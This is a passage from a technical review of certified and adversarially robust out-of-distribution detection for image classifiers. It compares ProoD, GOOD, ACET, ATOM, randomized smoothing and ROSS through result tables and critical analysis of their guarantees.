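The last hidden layer needs ordinary ReLU units because a leaky ReLU's output can be arbitrarily negative. A negative weight would turn that output into growing evidence that the input resembles the training data.

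The constraint also means that g can never exceed b, so with b = 0 the detector could never give an image more than a 50% chance of being in-distribution. Meinke and colleagues report that starting from b = 0 can cause problems early in training, and they started from b = 3 instead, which allows up to 95%.

A detector with one input and one hidden unit illustrates a failure of the slope condition. Let g(x) = 3 − 0.5 max(0, x), with two classes. As x increases from 0, w falls to 50% at x = 6 and to 0.09% at x = 20, where the final confidence is at most 50.05%. For negative x, the hidden unit outputs 0, so w stays at 95.3% however far x is from the training data. If the main network's confidence approaches 100% in that direction, the final confidence approaches 97.6%.

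The excluded case, in which all units in the last hidden layer are off along a ray, is therefore the worst one, because the detector then gives the highest in-distribution probability it can produce. Meinke and colleagues used optimization to search for such directions and found none. In all 100 directions the search produced, w eventually fell to zero. This supports the condition but does not prove it.

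They also measured the confidence of several CIFAR-10 classifiers while moving away from CIFAR-100 images in random directions. Confidence became low for GOOD and ProoD and close to 100% for all the others. GOOD is an ordinary ReLU network, but in the distant regions they examined, every unit in its last hidden layer output zero, so its logits were constant. The 2018 theorem excludes this case by assumption. No theorem guarantees that GOOD behaves this way in other directions.

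ProoD's theorem, unlike CCU's, gives no distance at which the confidence must be low. It also has little relevance to real images, like the other limit theorems.

### Results on near and far images

The main networks were a ResNet-18 for the CIFAR tasks and a 50-layer ResNet for Restricted ImageNet. Meinke and colleagues compared ProoD with outlier exposure, GOOD and two adversarial training methods, ACET and ATOM. ACET and ATOM train on attacked outliers, but ATOM, which Chen and colleagues published in 2021, also selects which outliers to use. In the next two tables, all CIFAR classifiers trained on outliers used OpenImages, and the attack radius was 0.01. Each group of three figures gives the AUC, the adversarial AUC and the guaranteed AUC.

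| CIFAR-10 classifier | Accuracy | Near: CIFAR-100 | Far: house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0% | 90.0 / 0.7 / 0 | 93.8 / 0.3 / 0 |
| Outlier exposure | 94.9% | 91.1 / 0.9 / 0 | 97.3 / 0.0 / 0 |
| ACET | 93.4% | 86.0 / 4.0 / 0 | 99.3 / 4.6 / 0 |
| ATOM | 93.6% | 78.3 / 21.7 / 0 | 94.4 / 24.1 / 0 |
| GOOD80 | 87.4% | 76.7 / 57.1 / 47.1 | 90.8 / 76.8 / 43.4 |
| ProoD's detector alone | – | 62.9 / 57.8 / 57.1 | 72.6 / 66.4 / 65.6 |
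| ProoD | 95.0% | 89.8 / 46.8 / 46.1 | 98.3 / 54.1 / 53.3 |

ProoD has about the same guaranteed AUC as GOOD80 on near images and makes fewer than half as many classification errors. On far images, ProoD does better on house numbers, but GOOD80 does better on classrooms (70.6% to 58.3%) and much better on smooth noise (72.9% to 38.2%). Meinke and colleagues call ProoD's guarantees comparable, if slightly worse, which understates the difference on noise.

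ProoD's certificates are tight on CIFAR-100, house numbers, classrooms and smooth noise. The adversarial and guaranteed AUCs on these datasets differ by at most 1.4 percentage points, so a better proof method could raise the guaranteed AUCs only slightly. On uniform noise, however, the adversarial AUC is 94.7% and the guaranteed AUC is 35.0%. Meinke and colleagues suspect that a stronger attack could lower the adversarial AUC.

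The certificates are tight, so they also show how weak ProoD is under attack. Its adversarial AUC is 54.1% on house numbers, barely better than guessing, and 46.8% on CIFAR-100 images, which is worse than guessing. The detector alone ranks attacked images better than the complete system does, but it performs too poorly on unaltered images to be used by itself.

The other two tasks show how the guarantees depend on the data:

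| Task and classifier | Accuracy | Nearer OOD images | Far OOD images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | | CIFAR-10 | House numbers |
| Outlier exposure | 77.3% | 77.4 / 0.2 / 0 | 92.3 / 0.0 / 0 |
| ACET | 73.0% | 73.0 / 1.4 / 0 | 97.8 / 0.7 / 0 |
| ATOM | 68.3% | 78.3 / 50.3 / 0 | 91.1 / 67.0 / 0 |
| ProoD | 77.2% | 76.6 / 17.4 / 17.3 | 91.5 / 19.8 / 19.7 |
| Restricted ImageNet | | Flowers | Cars |
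| Ordinary | 96.3% | 92.3 / 0.5 / 0 | 92.7 / 0.1 / 0 |
| Outlier exposure | 97.1% | 96.9 / 0.2 / 0 | 99.9 / 1.8 / 0 |
| ProoD | 97.3% | 96.9 / 58.0 / 57.5 | 99.9 / 66.2 / 65.7 |

The table has no rows for GOOD because its training failed on CIFAR-100 and nobody had scaled it to full-size photographs. Meinke and colleagues considered adversarial training too computationally demanding at that size, so the table also lacks ACET and ATOM results for Restricted ImageNet.

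On CIFAR-100, ProoD's guarantees are far below chance for both near and far images. One likely reason is that an accurate classifier of 100 classes has lower confidence on many familiar images, so fewer of them rank above the certified bounds. The large shift of 5 raises those bounds further, for example by turning a certified detector output of 0.1 into 0.94.

Restricted ImageNet gave the best results, which is encouraging because attackers can change far more pixel values in a full-size photograph than in a CIFAR image. But the task is easier in one respect, since the classifier only has to distinguish nine broad groups of animals. Among the OOD photographs, flowers are the hardest to certify because some in-distribution images show insects on flowers.

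ProoD's guarantees also extend beyond the training radius. At 8/255, about three times that radius, its guaranteed AUC for CIFAR-10 was still 39.2% on CIFAR-100 images and 50.2% on classroom images.

### Is the guarantee almost free?

The paper's title describes the guarantee as "(Almost) for Free". This holds for accuracy, where ProoD stays within 0.2 percentage points of outlier exposure on all three tasks in the tables. Its ordinary AUC on far images is also about the same.

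Near images are a partial exception, because ProoD's AUC on them is 1.3 points lower than that of outlier exposure for CIFAR-10 and 0.8 points lower for CIFAR-100. This puts it slightly below even the ordinary classifiers. When Meinke and colleagues trained on the tiny images instead, the difference shrank to 0.1 points for CIFAR-10 but grew to 3.4 for CIFAR-100, where ProoD's AUC was 80.5% and that of outlier exposure was 83.9%. They repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment five times and found no significant difference in accuracy or ordinary AUC, but they didn't repeat the CIFAR-100 experiment.

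Training takes longer too. The detector for CIFAR took about 16 hours on one graphics card, compared with a little over 4 hours for the main network. Choosing the shift requires training seven main networks, which brings the total to roughly 46 hours. Meinke and colleagues say that a tenth of the detector's training passes would have been enough, with slightly worse results. In use, the detector adds less than a third to the memory the main network needs.

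The guarantee sacrifices little performance, but it is of limited use to an operator, who has to choose a threshold. At a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, ProoD for CIFAR-10 accepts 48.0% of unaltered CIFAR-100 images and 9.1% of unaltered house-number images. Under attack, these rates rise to 99.7% and 100%, and the certified upper bounds are 99.9% and 100%. On Restricted ImageNet, the share of flower images accepted rises from 18.5% to 100% under attack.

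A detector can have both a guaranteed AUC of 53% and a guaranteed error rate of 100%. To accept 95% of familiar images, the threshold must be low enough to admit blurred and ambiguous ones, like the second cat in the example. A certified bound of 0.72 is below the confidence on most clear photographs, which helps the AUC, but it is still above that threshold. Meinke and colleagues acknowledge that no current method can give useful bounds on this error rate.

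The detector alone certifies that at most 65.2% of attacked flowers pass the 95% threshold, but it also accepts 59.2% of unaltered ones. The guarantee barely reduces performance only because the shift greatly weakens it.

### Two defences that failed under better attacks

The same paper reports that ACET and ATOM are much less robust than published results suggested. Chen and colleagues had claimed nearly perfect adversarial AUCs for both methods at a radius of 8/255. Meinke and colleagues took the trained classifiers that accompanied that paper and attacked them at the smaller radius of 0.01, which should have been easier to withstand. These are the AUCs before and after the attack:

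| Published classifier | Near: the other CIFAR set | Far: house numbers | Far: classrooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATOM, CIFAR-10 | 93.7% → 14.4% | 99.6% → 8.6% | 99.7% → 40.0% |
| ATOM, CIFAR-100 | 64.3% → 0.2% | 93.6% → 0.2% | 97.5% → 9.3% |
| ACET, CIFAR-10 | 91.2% → 80.5% | 95.3% → 87.6% | 98.9% → 95.0% |
| ACET, CIFAR-100 | 79.8% → 0.2% | 90.2% → 0.0% | 96.0% → 2.1% |

Three of the four classifiers had almost no robustness. The exception, ACET for CIFAR-10, held up well, although a stronger attack might break it.

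The earlier tests probably missed these weaknesses because of flat regions around the outliers, the same problem that hampers attacks on GOOD. Meinke and colleagues took the result as an argument for proofs.

ACET's failure is awkward for the Tübingen group because Hein had proposed the method. But his original tests covered attacks on noise and did not support the claims that Chen and colleagues later made about real images.

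The results also varied greatly between training runs. When Meinke and colleagues retrained both methods with their own architecture and OpenImages, ATOM became fairly robust on CIFAR-100 but lost 9 percentage points of accuracy. ACET on CIFAR-10 lost nearly all its robustness, with an adversarial AUC of 4.0% on CIFAR-100 images, compared with 80.5% for the published classifier and 74.5% in earlier tests by Bitterwolf and colleagues. The cause is unclear because the outliers, architectures and attacks differed, but a good score for one ACET classifier is evidently weak evidence that another will be robust.

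A classifier can also be robust on OOD images without any training on outliers. Meinke and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 classifier that others had trained to keep the same label when a familiar image is attacked. Its adversarial AUC on CIFAR-100 images was 75.3%, far higher than ProoD's, but its accuracy was only 87.4%. Adding ProoD's detector guaranteed an AUC of at least 14.3%. The guarantee is this low because the bound assumes a softmax probability of 1 and ignores the classifier's robustness. Certifying that robustness would require a proof about the large network itself.

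### Certifying a network after training

In *Verifying Probabilistic Specifications with Functional Lagrangians*, Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues (2021) tried to prove such bounds for networks that were not trained with certification in mind. Plain interval bounds are usually useless for these networks, so they tightened the bounds with Lagrangian relaxation, a standard optimization technique.

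In the small network that illustrated interval bounds, the input x lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and the hidden units have the weighted sums a₁ = 2x − 0.5 and a₂ = 1 − x. Both sums are positive in this range, so the logit difference is a₁ + a₂. Interval bounds let the two sums vary independently, so they give an upper bound of 1.3 on the difference.

Lagrangian relaxation also lets a₁ and a₂ vary freely, but it adds a charge for values that don't fit the same x. It maximizes

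a₁ + a₂ + θ₁(2x − 0.5 − a₁) + θ₂(1 − x − a₂).

The penalty terms are zero whenever a₁ and a₂ come from an actual input, so the maximum is a valid upper bound for any choice of θ₁ and θ₂. Setting both to 0 gives the interval bound of 1.3. Setting both to 1 cancels a₁ and a₂ and leaves x + 0.5, whose maximum of 1.1 is exact. For a larger network, a computer searches for the multipliers that give the lowest bound.

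Berrada and colleagues generalize this by allowing the penalty to be any function of a layer's values. They prove that the bound becomes exact if the functions are flexible enough, though finding those functions is intractable in general. Their main OOD experiments use linear penalties.

The method also covers networks with random components, such as Monte Carlo dropout networks and Bayesian networks, for which it bounds the average softmax probability. For dropout networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on CIFAR-100 images, the results at a radius of 0.001 were:

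| Network | Adversarial AUC | Guaranteed AUC, bound propagation | Guaranteed AUC, Lagrangian | Median time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 83,000 weights | 60.9% | 0% | 25.6% | 86 seconds |
| 200,000 weights | 64.7% | 0% | 25.8% | 123 seconds |
| 500,000 weights | 67.4% | 0% | 29.5% | 420 seconds |

Guaranteeing an AUC above zero for dropout networks not trained for certification is an achievement. But ProoD guarantees 46.1% on the same pair of datasets at ten times the radius, with a calculation that takes about as much computation as running its small detector twice. The networks and their training differ, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the proof method. The dropout networks' true worst-case AUC could lie anywhere in the gap of more than 35 points between their guaranteed and adversarial AUCs, while ProoD's gap on these images is 0.7 points.

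The guarantees also weaken quickly as the ball grows. For a dropout network that classifies handwritten digits, the guaranteed AUC against letters fell from 29.8% at a radius of 0.01 to 3.1% at 0.05.

The last step of the calculation limits the number of classes the method can handle. To bound the softmax exactly, the method checks every combination in which each logit is at its lower limit, at its upper limit or in between. That makes 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations for ten classes, but more than 10⁴⁷ for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100.

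Meinke and colleagues describe the networks of Berrada and colleagues as ACET models and rate GOOD's guarantees as significantly better. That rating is fair, since GOOD80 guarantees an AUC of 42.3% at a radius of 0.01. But the final version of the paper by Berrada and colleagues contains no ACET network. The closest is a digit classifier trained with CEDA. Berrada and colleagues bounded its average confidence under random pixel noise of at most 0.04. Its guaranteed AUC was 5.4% when the proof treated the noise as a worst-case attack and 23.2% when it used the noise's statistical properties.

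## Random smoothing and uncertified robust detectors, 2021 to 2026

ProoD can certify only its small detector, because interval bounds are too loose for a large ordinary network. Randomized smoothing avoids this limit by using only a network's outputs. It runs the network on many noisy copies of the input and combines the resulting scores into a smoothed score, such as their average or median. The certificate covers only the smoothed score, so an operator who wants the guarantee has to use that score instead of the original network's.

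### Why noise leads to a bound

Suppose we add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value of an image x. The noisy copies form a cloud centred on x. If an attacker moves the image by a straight-line (ℓ2) distance r, the cloud moves by r too. If r is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the distribution of the classifier's scores over the noisy copies cannot change much.

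To make this exact, take any set of images, such as all those with a score above 0.8, and let p be the probability that a noisy copy of x falls into it. After a move of length r, this probability is at most

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below t. The ratio of the two clouds' densities depends only on the position along the direction of the move. Among all sets with probability p, the one that gains most is therefore the half-space at the far end of that direction, and the formula gives its new probability.

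The simplest way to summarize a detector's scores on noisy copies of an input is to average them. *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Franco, Korth and colleagues, 2023) proves that if the scores lie between 0 and 1 and the Gaussian noise has standard deviation σ, this average changes by at most √(2/π)/σ per unit of distance the input moves. With σ = 0.12, an average confidence of 20% can rise to at most 40% within a distance of 0.03.

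If a detection score has no fixed range, a single extreme value can shift the average by any amount. *Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposed using the median instead, to certify systems that locate objects in images. Let q be the score that a share Φ(r/σ) of the noisy copies of x do not exceed. A noisy copy then scores above q with probability Φ(−r/σ). After x moves by at most r, this probability is at most Φ(−r/σ + r/σ) = Φ(0) = 1/2, so the median of the new scores is at most q.

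### A worked example

Suppose the three-class animal classifier receives a photograph of a car, and its confidences under noise with σ = 0.12 have a median of 0.38. The formula gives the values in the middle column of the table, and the scores in the last column are invented.

| Radius r | Percentile that bounds the median | Confidence at that percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50th | 0.38 |
| 0.06 | 69th | 0.45 |
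| 0.12 | 84th | 0.61 |
| 0.24 | 98th | 0.93 |

An attacker who changes the photograph by at most 0.12 therefore cannot raise the median confidence above 0.61. A detector with a threshold of 0.65 would still reject the car, although some individual noisy copies get much higher confidence.

In practice, one has to estimate the percentiles from a finite sample of scores. With 1,000 noisy copies and r = 0.06, one can use the 740th lowest score as the bound instead of the 691st, because the chance that it is below the true 69th percentile is less than 0.1%. If that score is 0.47, the certificate is 0.47 instead of 0.45.

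The number of copies also limits the radius, because the bound cannot exceed the highest score in the sample. At a failure probability of 0.1%, 25 copies can certify a radius of at most 0.70σ, 1,000 copies 2.46σ and 10,000 copies 3.20σ.

### Smoothing compared with interval bounds

| | Interval bounds | Smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| Region | a cube, with a limit on each pixel value | a sphere, with a limit on the total distance |
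| Guarantee | certain | can fail with a small, chosen probability |
| Cost per certificate | about two passes through the network | often thousands of passes |
| Network | needs an architecture and training that keep the bounds tight | any network, but it must work on noisy images |

The ℓ2-ball and the ℓ∞-ball differ greatly for images. To reach the corners of an ℓ∞-ball of radius 0.01 around a CIFAR-10 photograph, smoothing with σ = 0.12 would need a radius of 4.6σ and at least 3.6 million noisy copies. Raising σ to 0.55 would reduce the required radius to about one σ, but that much noise would obscure the picture. Conversely, an ℓ2-ball of radius 0.12 includes images in which a single pixel value has changed by 0.12, which are far outside the ℓ∞-ball.

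### Certifying a yes-or-no decision

Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, applied smoothing to Dirichlet-based classifiers, which output a positive number for each class instead of a probability. Dividing each number by their total gives the class probabilities, and the total measures how much evidence the classifier has. Outputs of (1, 1, 1) and (100, 100, 100) both give each class a probability of 1/3, but the first means that the classifier has no evidence about the input, while the second means that it has good evidence that the input is ambiguous. Softmax confidence is the same in both cases, so the total could help with OOD detection.

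They tested four such models, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and house numbers as OOD images. The detection score was the differential entropy, which is high when the predicted distribution over class probabilities is spread out. They used a threshold on this score to classify each input as "familiar" or "unfamiliar". If a share p of the noisy copies gets the same decision, and p is more than half, the majority decision cannot change within a radius of σΦ⁻¹(p). For σ = 0.1 and p = 99%, the radius is 0.23.

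The table shows how many images of each kind had a decision that was both correct and certified, after ordinary training.

| Model | σ = 0.1: CIFAR-10 / house numbers | σ = 0.5: CIFAR-10 / house numbers |
|---|---|---|
| PriorNet | 83.2% / 3.7% | 100% / 0% |
| PostNet | 23.6% / 99.3% | 0% / 100% |
| DDNet | 63.7% / 27.9% | 53.0% / 77.6% |
| EvNet | 53.2% / 54.9% | 13.1% / 94.3% |

With σ = 0.5, PriorNet certified every CIFAR-10 photograph as familiar, at an average radius of 1.47, but certified no house numbers as unfamiliar. Evidently it classifies almost any noisy image as familiar. PostNet does the opposite, classifying almost any noisy image as unfamiliar. A detector that always gives the same answer is perfectly robust, so the share of images certified is informative only when both familiar and unfamiliar images are counted.

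A certified decision can also be wrong. With σ = 0.1, 74.9% of PostNet's decisions were certified but wrong, apparently on CIFAR-10 photographs that it classified as unfamiliar. Training on noisy images gave a better balance, with certified shares of 63.3% for photographs and 93.4% for house numbers, but no model did equally well on both.

Kopetzki and colleagues also attacked the score directly. PostNet's area under the precision-recall curve was 81.8% on unaltered images. It fell to 23.3% when they altered the house-number images by an ℓ2 distance of up to 0.5, and to 22.4% when they altered the CIFAR-10 photographs instead. The final version of the paper (Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues, 2021) adds median smoothing and reports a significant gain in robustness from it, whereas adversarial training had only a minor effect.

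### Denoising before classification

An ordinary classifier often fails on noisy images. Chiang and colleagues put a denoising network in front of their system, which improved its accuracy according to *Stochastic BIQA* (2024). Franco and colleagues use a diffusion model, which is a network trained to turn noise into images in many small steps. Their method, DISTRO, adds noise to the input, removes it in a single step and passes the result to ProoD's main network. It uses only one step because repeated denoising would gradually replace details of the image with invented ones. ProoD's certified detector receives the original input, so its interval bounds and behaviour at infinity are unchanged.

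The results below are averages over CIFAR-100 or CIFAR-10, images of house numbers, several other image sets and two kinds of noise. The attacks and interval certificates use ε = 0.01.

| Task and method | Accuracy | AUC | Adversarial AUC | Guaranteed AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ProoD | 95.5% | 98.7% | 64.2% | 59.6% |
| CIFAR-10, DISTRO | 95.5% | 98.7% | 83.2% | 59.5% |
| CIFAR-100, ProoD | 76.8% | 90.9% | 43.8% | 37.7% |
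| CIFAR-100, DISTRO | 76.8% | 90.9% | 62.8% | 37.5% |

The denoiser barely reduces performance on unaltered images and does not improve the guarantee. It raises the adversarial AUC by 19 points on both tasks, but part of that gain could come from weak attacks. Franco and colleagues note that random noise makes standard attacks much less effective because it disturbs the gradients they follow. When they retrained all methods with the same architecture and outliers, the gain shrank to 7 points for CIFAR-10 and 3 points for CIFAR-100. The guaranteed AUC fell by 4 and 8 points, respectively.

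The denoiser helps with images like the training data. With σ = 0.12, smoothing certified the correct label within some positive radius for 82.8% of CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 33.9% for ProoD without the denoiser.

### An ℓ2 score that is not a worst case

Franco and colleagues also report a guaranteed AUC for ℓ2-balls, which can be computed for any classifier. On CIFAR-10 it is 89.0% for DISTRO, 52.4% for ProoD and 48.9% for an ordinary network, for which interval bounds give no guarantee. They computed it using 10,000 noisy copies of each image, with σ = 0.12 and a failure probability of 0.1%.

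The figure comes from the following theorem. If the highest average class probability p is above 1/2, then no class exceeds

p + √(2/π) Φ⁻¹(p)

within a radius of σΦ⁻¹(p). For p = 60%, the bound is 80% within a radius of 0.03. Above about p = 66% it exceeds 100% and is therefore useless.

The theorem is correct, but the AUC built on it does not measure the worst case. A good classifier should be unsure about OOD images, so p is often below 1/2 for them, and the theorem then certifies no ball. Franco and colleagues give these images a score of 0, as if they had proved the lowest possible confidence. They say that the limit on the rate of change does not hold for such images, but their proof of that limit does not use the condition on p. They could have fixed a radius and bounded the confidence of every OOD image, as in the example where 20% can rise to at most 40%.

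Franco and colleagues also replace the confidence of familiar images with the same upper bound. Because the bound rises with p, images with p above 1/2 keep their order. The resulting AUC is therefore close to that of the smoothed classifier on unattacked images, with all images at or below 1/2 tied at zero. They do warn against comparing this AUC with the guaranteed AUC from interval bounds.

The abstract's improvement of about 13% on CIFAR-10 is an average over 13 measures. The three ℓ2 scores account for more than half of it, and results under attack account for almost all of the rest. In the retraining experiment, ATOM's guaranteed AUC of 97.6% cannot be right, because it is higher than its adversarial AUC of 62.8% at the same radius.

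### Robustness claims based on tests alone

Most work on robust OOD detection offers no certificate. Azizmalayeri and colleagues drew attention to its weaknesses in 2022 with *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method Is Not Robust!* In response, some later detectors perturb the input themselves. PRO, from 2025, takes several gradient steps that lower an image's detection score, because OOD images' scores usually fall further than those of familiar images. The older ODIN takes a step that raises the score, because the scores of familiar images usually rise more.

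Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, argue that such methods protect in one direction only. Their own method, ROSS, uses random noise instead, with 25 copies per image and σ = 0.1. It works with any existing detection score and needs no retraining. Besides the median m of the 25 scores, it computes their median absolute deviation d, which is the typical distance of a score from m. The final score is

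min(S₉₅, m) + max(0, m − S₉₅) · (1 + λ/d).

S₉₅ is the threshold that 95% of held-out familiar images pass, and λ is 0.05. Suppose S₉₅ is 0.6 and two images each have a median score of 0.9. The image with d = 0.05 gets a final score of 1.20, and the one with d = 0.25 gets 0.96. An image with a median of 0.4 is below the threshold and keeps that score however stable it is, so the method doesn't reward images that consistently look unfamiliar.

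The bonus relies on OOD images having less stable scores than familiar ones. This holds on average for CIFAR-10, where stability alone gives an AUC of 70.5%. But the AUC is 34.4% for CIFAR-100 and 38.4% for ImageNet, so familiar images tend to be less stable there. On both, the complete method performs almost the same as the plain median, with AUCs of 84.21% and 84.18% respectively on ImageNet. Even on CIFAR-10, the bonus raised the AUC for only one of the four scores that Stoica and colleagues tried. For the energy score, it reduced the AUC from 87.5% to 84.4%, though it also reduced the share of OOD images accepted at the 95% threshold.

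Most of the robustness thus seems to come from the noise, which has a price. These are AUCs for ROSS on CIFAR-10, averaged over six OOD sets, with attacks on the OOD images:

| Noise σ | No attack | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 91.2% | 77.7% | 55.7% | 18.9% |
| 0.05 | 89.6% | 79.3% | 66.7% | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 84.7% | 78.8% | 71.6% | 54.3% |
| 0.25 | 58.8% | 57.7% | 57.2% | 50.5% |

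Stoica and colleagues describe the loss of performance on unaltered images at σ = 0.1 as minimal, but the AUC is 6.4 points lower than at the lowest noise level, and the share of OOD images accepted at the 95% threshold rises from 32% to 46%. The extra computing time is small if a graphics card processes the 25 copies together. Stoica and colleagues measured 11.4 milliseconds per image instead of 9.6.

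### Attacks on familiar images

Stoica and colleagues test two attacks separately. One lowers the scores of familiar images so that the detector rejects them, and the other raises the scores of OOD images. The table gives the AUCs at ε = 4/255. The last three rows use fDBD, a score based on the distance to the boundaries between classes.

| Detector | CIFAR-10: familiar attacked / OOD attacked | CIFAR-100: familiar attacked / OOD attacked |
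|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 48.7% / 25.1% | 32.4% / 21.8% |
| ODIN | 50.4% / 25.9% | 27.8% / 31.4% |
| fDBD | 58.9% / 43.5% | 32.9% / 30.4% |
| PRO with fDBD | 72.4% / 47.6% | 38.8% / 28.4% |
| ROSS with fDBD | 74.3% / 74.6% | 57.1% / 58.5% |

ROSS is about equally robust whether the attacker changes the in-distribution images or the OOD images, while PRO is much weaker when the attacker changes the OOD images. On CIFAR-100, PRO makes fDBD slightly worse against that attack. At ε = 8/255, ROSS with fDBD falls to 58.8% on CIFAR-10 and 44.7% on CIFAR-100 when the OOD images are attacked.

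Only the second figure in each pair resembles the adversarial AUCs of ProoD and GOOD, for which familiar images stay unaltered. An attacker who changes familiar and unfamiliar images at once could push the AUC below either figure, so a robust AUC is meaningless unless the paper states which images the attacker may change. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, instead certify that their detector rejects familiar images when a small change has altered the predicted label. This guarantee does not cover images from outside the classes.

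The 74.6% on attacked OOD images is far better than ProoD's adversarial AUCs of 46.8% and 54.1% for CIFAR-10, and at a larger radius, but the attacks mostly targeted the underlying score rather than ROSS itself. Stoica and colleagues argue that targeting the underlying score gives the attacker more precise gradients at such low noise. They also tried an attack aimed at ROSS, on CIFAR-10 with five noisy copies and ε = 4/255, and found it about 3 points weaker. One such test is little evidence, since ATOM and most of the ACET classifiers collapsed under better attacks.

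Median smoothing allows certificates, but ROSS does not provide any, and its 25 noisy copies per image would be too few to certify much. If σ = 0.1 refers to pixel values between 0 and 1, the largest ℓ2 radius that 25 copies could certify for the median on a CIFAR image is about 0.07. The largest ℓ∞-ball within that radius allows each pixel value to change by only a third of a brightness level, while the weakest attack in the tests allows two levels. Certifying the median against that attack would take about a million noisy copies per image.

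## Whether the guarantees hold on realistic novel inputs

A certificate from GOOD or ProoD covers one image and everything within the chosen radius of it. Suppose the animal classifier assigns 98% confidence to a photograph of a car. An operator could compute an upper bound on the confidence within the ball around that photograph, but the bound must be at least 98% because the ball includes the photograph itself. A low bound is possible only where the confidence is already low, so a certificate can't expose a mistake on an incoming image. It limits what an attacker could do to images that researchers have already collected, and any conclusion about other images is a generalization from those.

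### Proved for the tested images, observed for new ones

Bitterwolf and colleagues found that GOOD's guarantees carried over from the training outliers to datasets the classifier had never seen, and Meinke and colleagues found the same for ProoD. These findings are empirical. The interval calculation does not imply that a network with low bounds on confidence around one set of images will have low bounds around another.

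At a radius of 0.3, the GOOD100 classifier for handwritten digits had a guaranteed AUC of 100% on uniform noise, 99.4% on grey versions of CIFAR-10 photographs, 78.0% on clothing and 3.3% on letters. This order makes sense in hindsight, since letters look most like digits, but it doesn't follow from any theorem.

For the letters, the certified upper bounds on confidence average 99.2%, which is higher than the classifier's average confidence on genuine digits. The bounds are correct but useless, because no threshold based on them would reject altered letters and still accept most digits.

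A guaranteed AUC is also an average over a sample. To limit the computation needed for the attacks, Meinke and colleagues tested their CIFAR classifiers on 1,000 images from most of the OOD sets and 300 classroom images, and their Restricted ImageNet classifiers on 400 images from each set. The certified bounds are certain only for those images. If the images are a random sample, standard statistics can extend the result to the rest of the same source. For example, ProoD's guaranteed AUC on 1,000 images of house numbers was 53.3%. By Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average, the guaranteed AUC for all such images is at least 49.4%, with 95% confidence. This calculation treats the familiar test images as fixed.

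That extension works only if future images come from the same source as the sample, so it does not cover new kinds of input, which by definition come from a different source.

A stricter measure would score a detector by the worst image in the whole OOD distribution. Meinke and colleagues reject this score as uninteresting because a single image with high confidence would bring it close to zero. Their guaranteed AUC accounts for an attacker who can alter every image, but it still averages over the images, so it can be high even if the classifier is fully confident on a few of them.

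### Images cannot move to infinity

The limit theorems describe a classifier's confidence when an input x is multiplied by a factor t that grows without bound. If pixel values must lie between 0 and 1, a photograph whose brightest value is 0.8 can be multiplied by at most 1.25 and still be a valid image. If the photograph contains a fully white pixel, t cannot exceed 1. The tests that multiplied noise by factors of 100 to 10,000 therefore used inputs that no ordinary image file can contain.

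Many systems subtract an average image first, so the origin is a medium grey and scaling raises the contrast. This allows somewhat larger scaling factors, but pixel values still reach their limits a short distance along the ray.

The theorems still have practical meaning for measurements without an upper limit, such as the prediction time in the Alzheimer's forecasts. CCU's theorem also gives a finite distance, and some noise images lie farther than that from the training data, although its bounds for ℓ∞-balls are vacuous.

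Certificates for balls do not have this problem. Bitterwolf et al. and Meinke et al. both restrict the ball to valid images, so an attacker can choose only pictures that a file could contain.

### How much a radius of 0.01 covers

At a radius of 0.01, each pixel value can move up or down by at most two of the usual 256 brightness levels. That allows up to five options per value, and up to about 10^2,147 versions of a CIFAR-10 image. A proof is useful in practice because nobody could test them all, but they all look like the same picture to a person.

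The ball spans at most 2% of the range of each of the 3,072 pixel values, so covering the space of all images would take more than 10^5,219 such balls. Most of that space is noise that no camera will record, so it doesn't need to be covered. But even a second photograph of the same object normally needs its own certificate.

Increasing the radius helps only while the ball around an OOD image contains no images that the classifier should recognize. Around a uniformly grey image of value 0.5, a ball of radius 0.5 contains every possible image, including every cat in the training set. A classifier that is rightly confident about cats therefore has high confidence somewhere in that ball, so no valid proof can give a low upper bound on confidence across it. For a classifier trained to recognize dogs, the ball around a photograph of a wolf probably can't grow much before it includes images of dogs.

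### Weather, movement and new objects

Ordinary changes to a scene are often much larger than the radius. Suppose thin fog mixes 10% of a light grey, with value 0.8, into a photograph. A black pixel then changes from 0 to 0.08, which is eight times the radius. Only pixels that started between 0.7 and 0.9 stay within the radius of 0.01. Moving the picture sideways by one pixel can change a value at a sharp edge from 0 to 1, which is 100 times the radius. Salehi and colleagues mention a related problem with detectors that try to reproduce their input. A one-pixel shift is enough to cause a large error, even if the detector otherwise reproduces the picture perfectly.

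Small or local changes can fall outside the ball too. Kwiatkowska and Zhang show a dashboard photograph in which turning one pixel green causes a network to classify a red traffic light as green. A person might overlook that pixel, but no certificate with a radius of 0.01 covers the change. They also show a speed sign on which someone has altered the digit 3. Both images are in-distribution, but someone who wants an OOD image accepted could make the same kinds of change.

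Meinke and colleagues note that ProoD's architecture would allow other families of change to be certified, but that this would require going beyond interval bounds. The fog example suggests why. An interval calculation can start from any range for each pixel value, so it could enclose every fog density between 0 and 10%. The resulting bound would be valid, but it would also cover images with fog in only every second pixel, because the intervals let 3,072 values vary independently even though a single number describes the fog density. For rotation, the ranges near edges would be even wider.

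A foggy photograph of an out-of-distribution object, such as a car, needs its own certificate even if the clear photograph already has one. A foggy photograph of a cat is still in-distribution, so low confidence on it would only be a cautious mistake.

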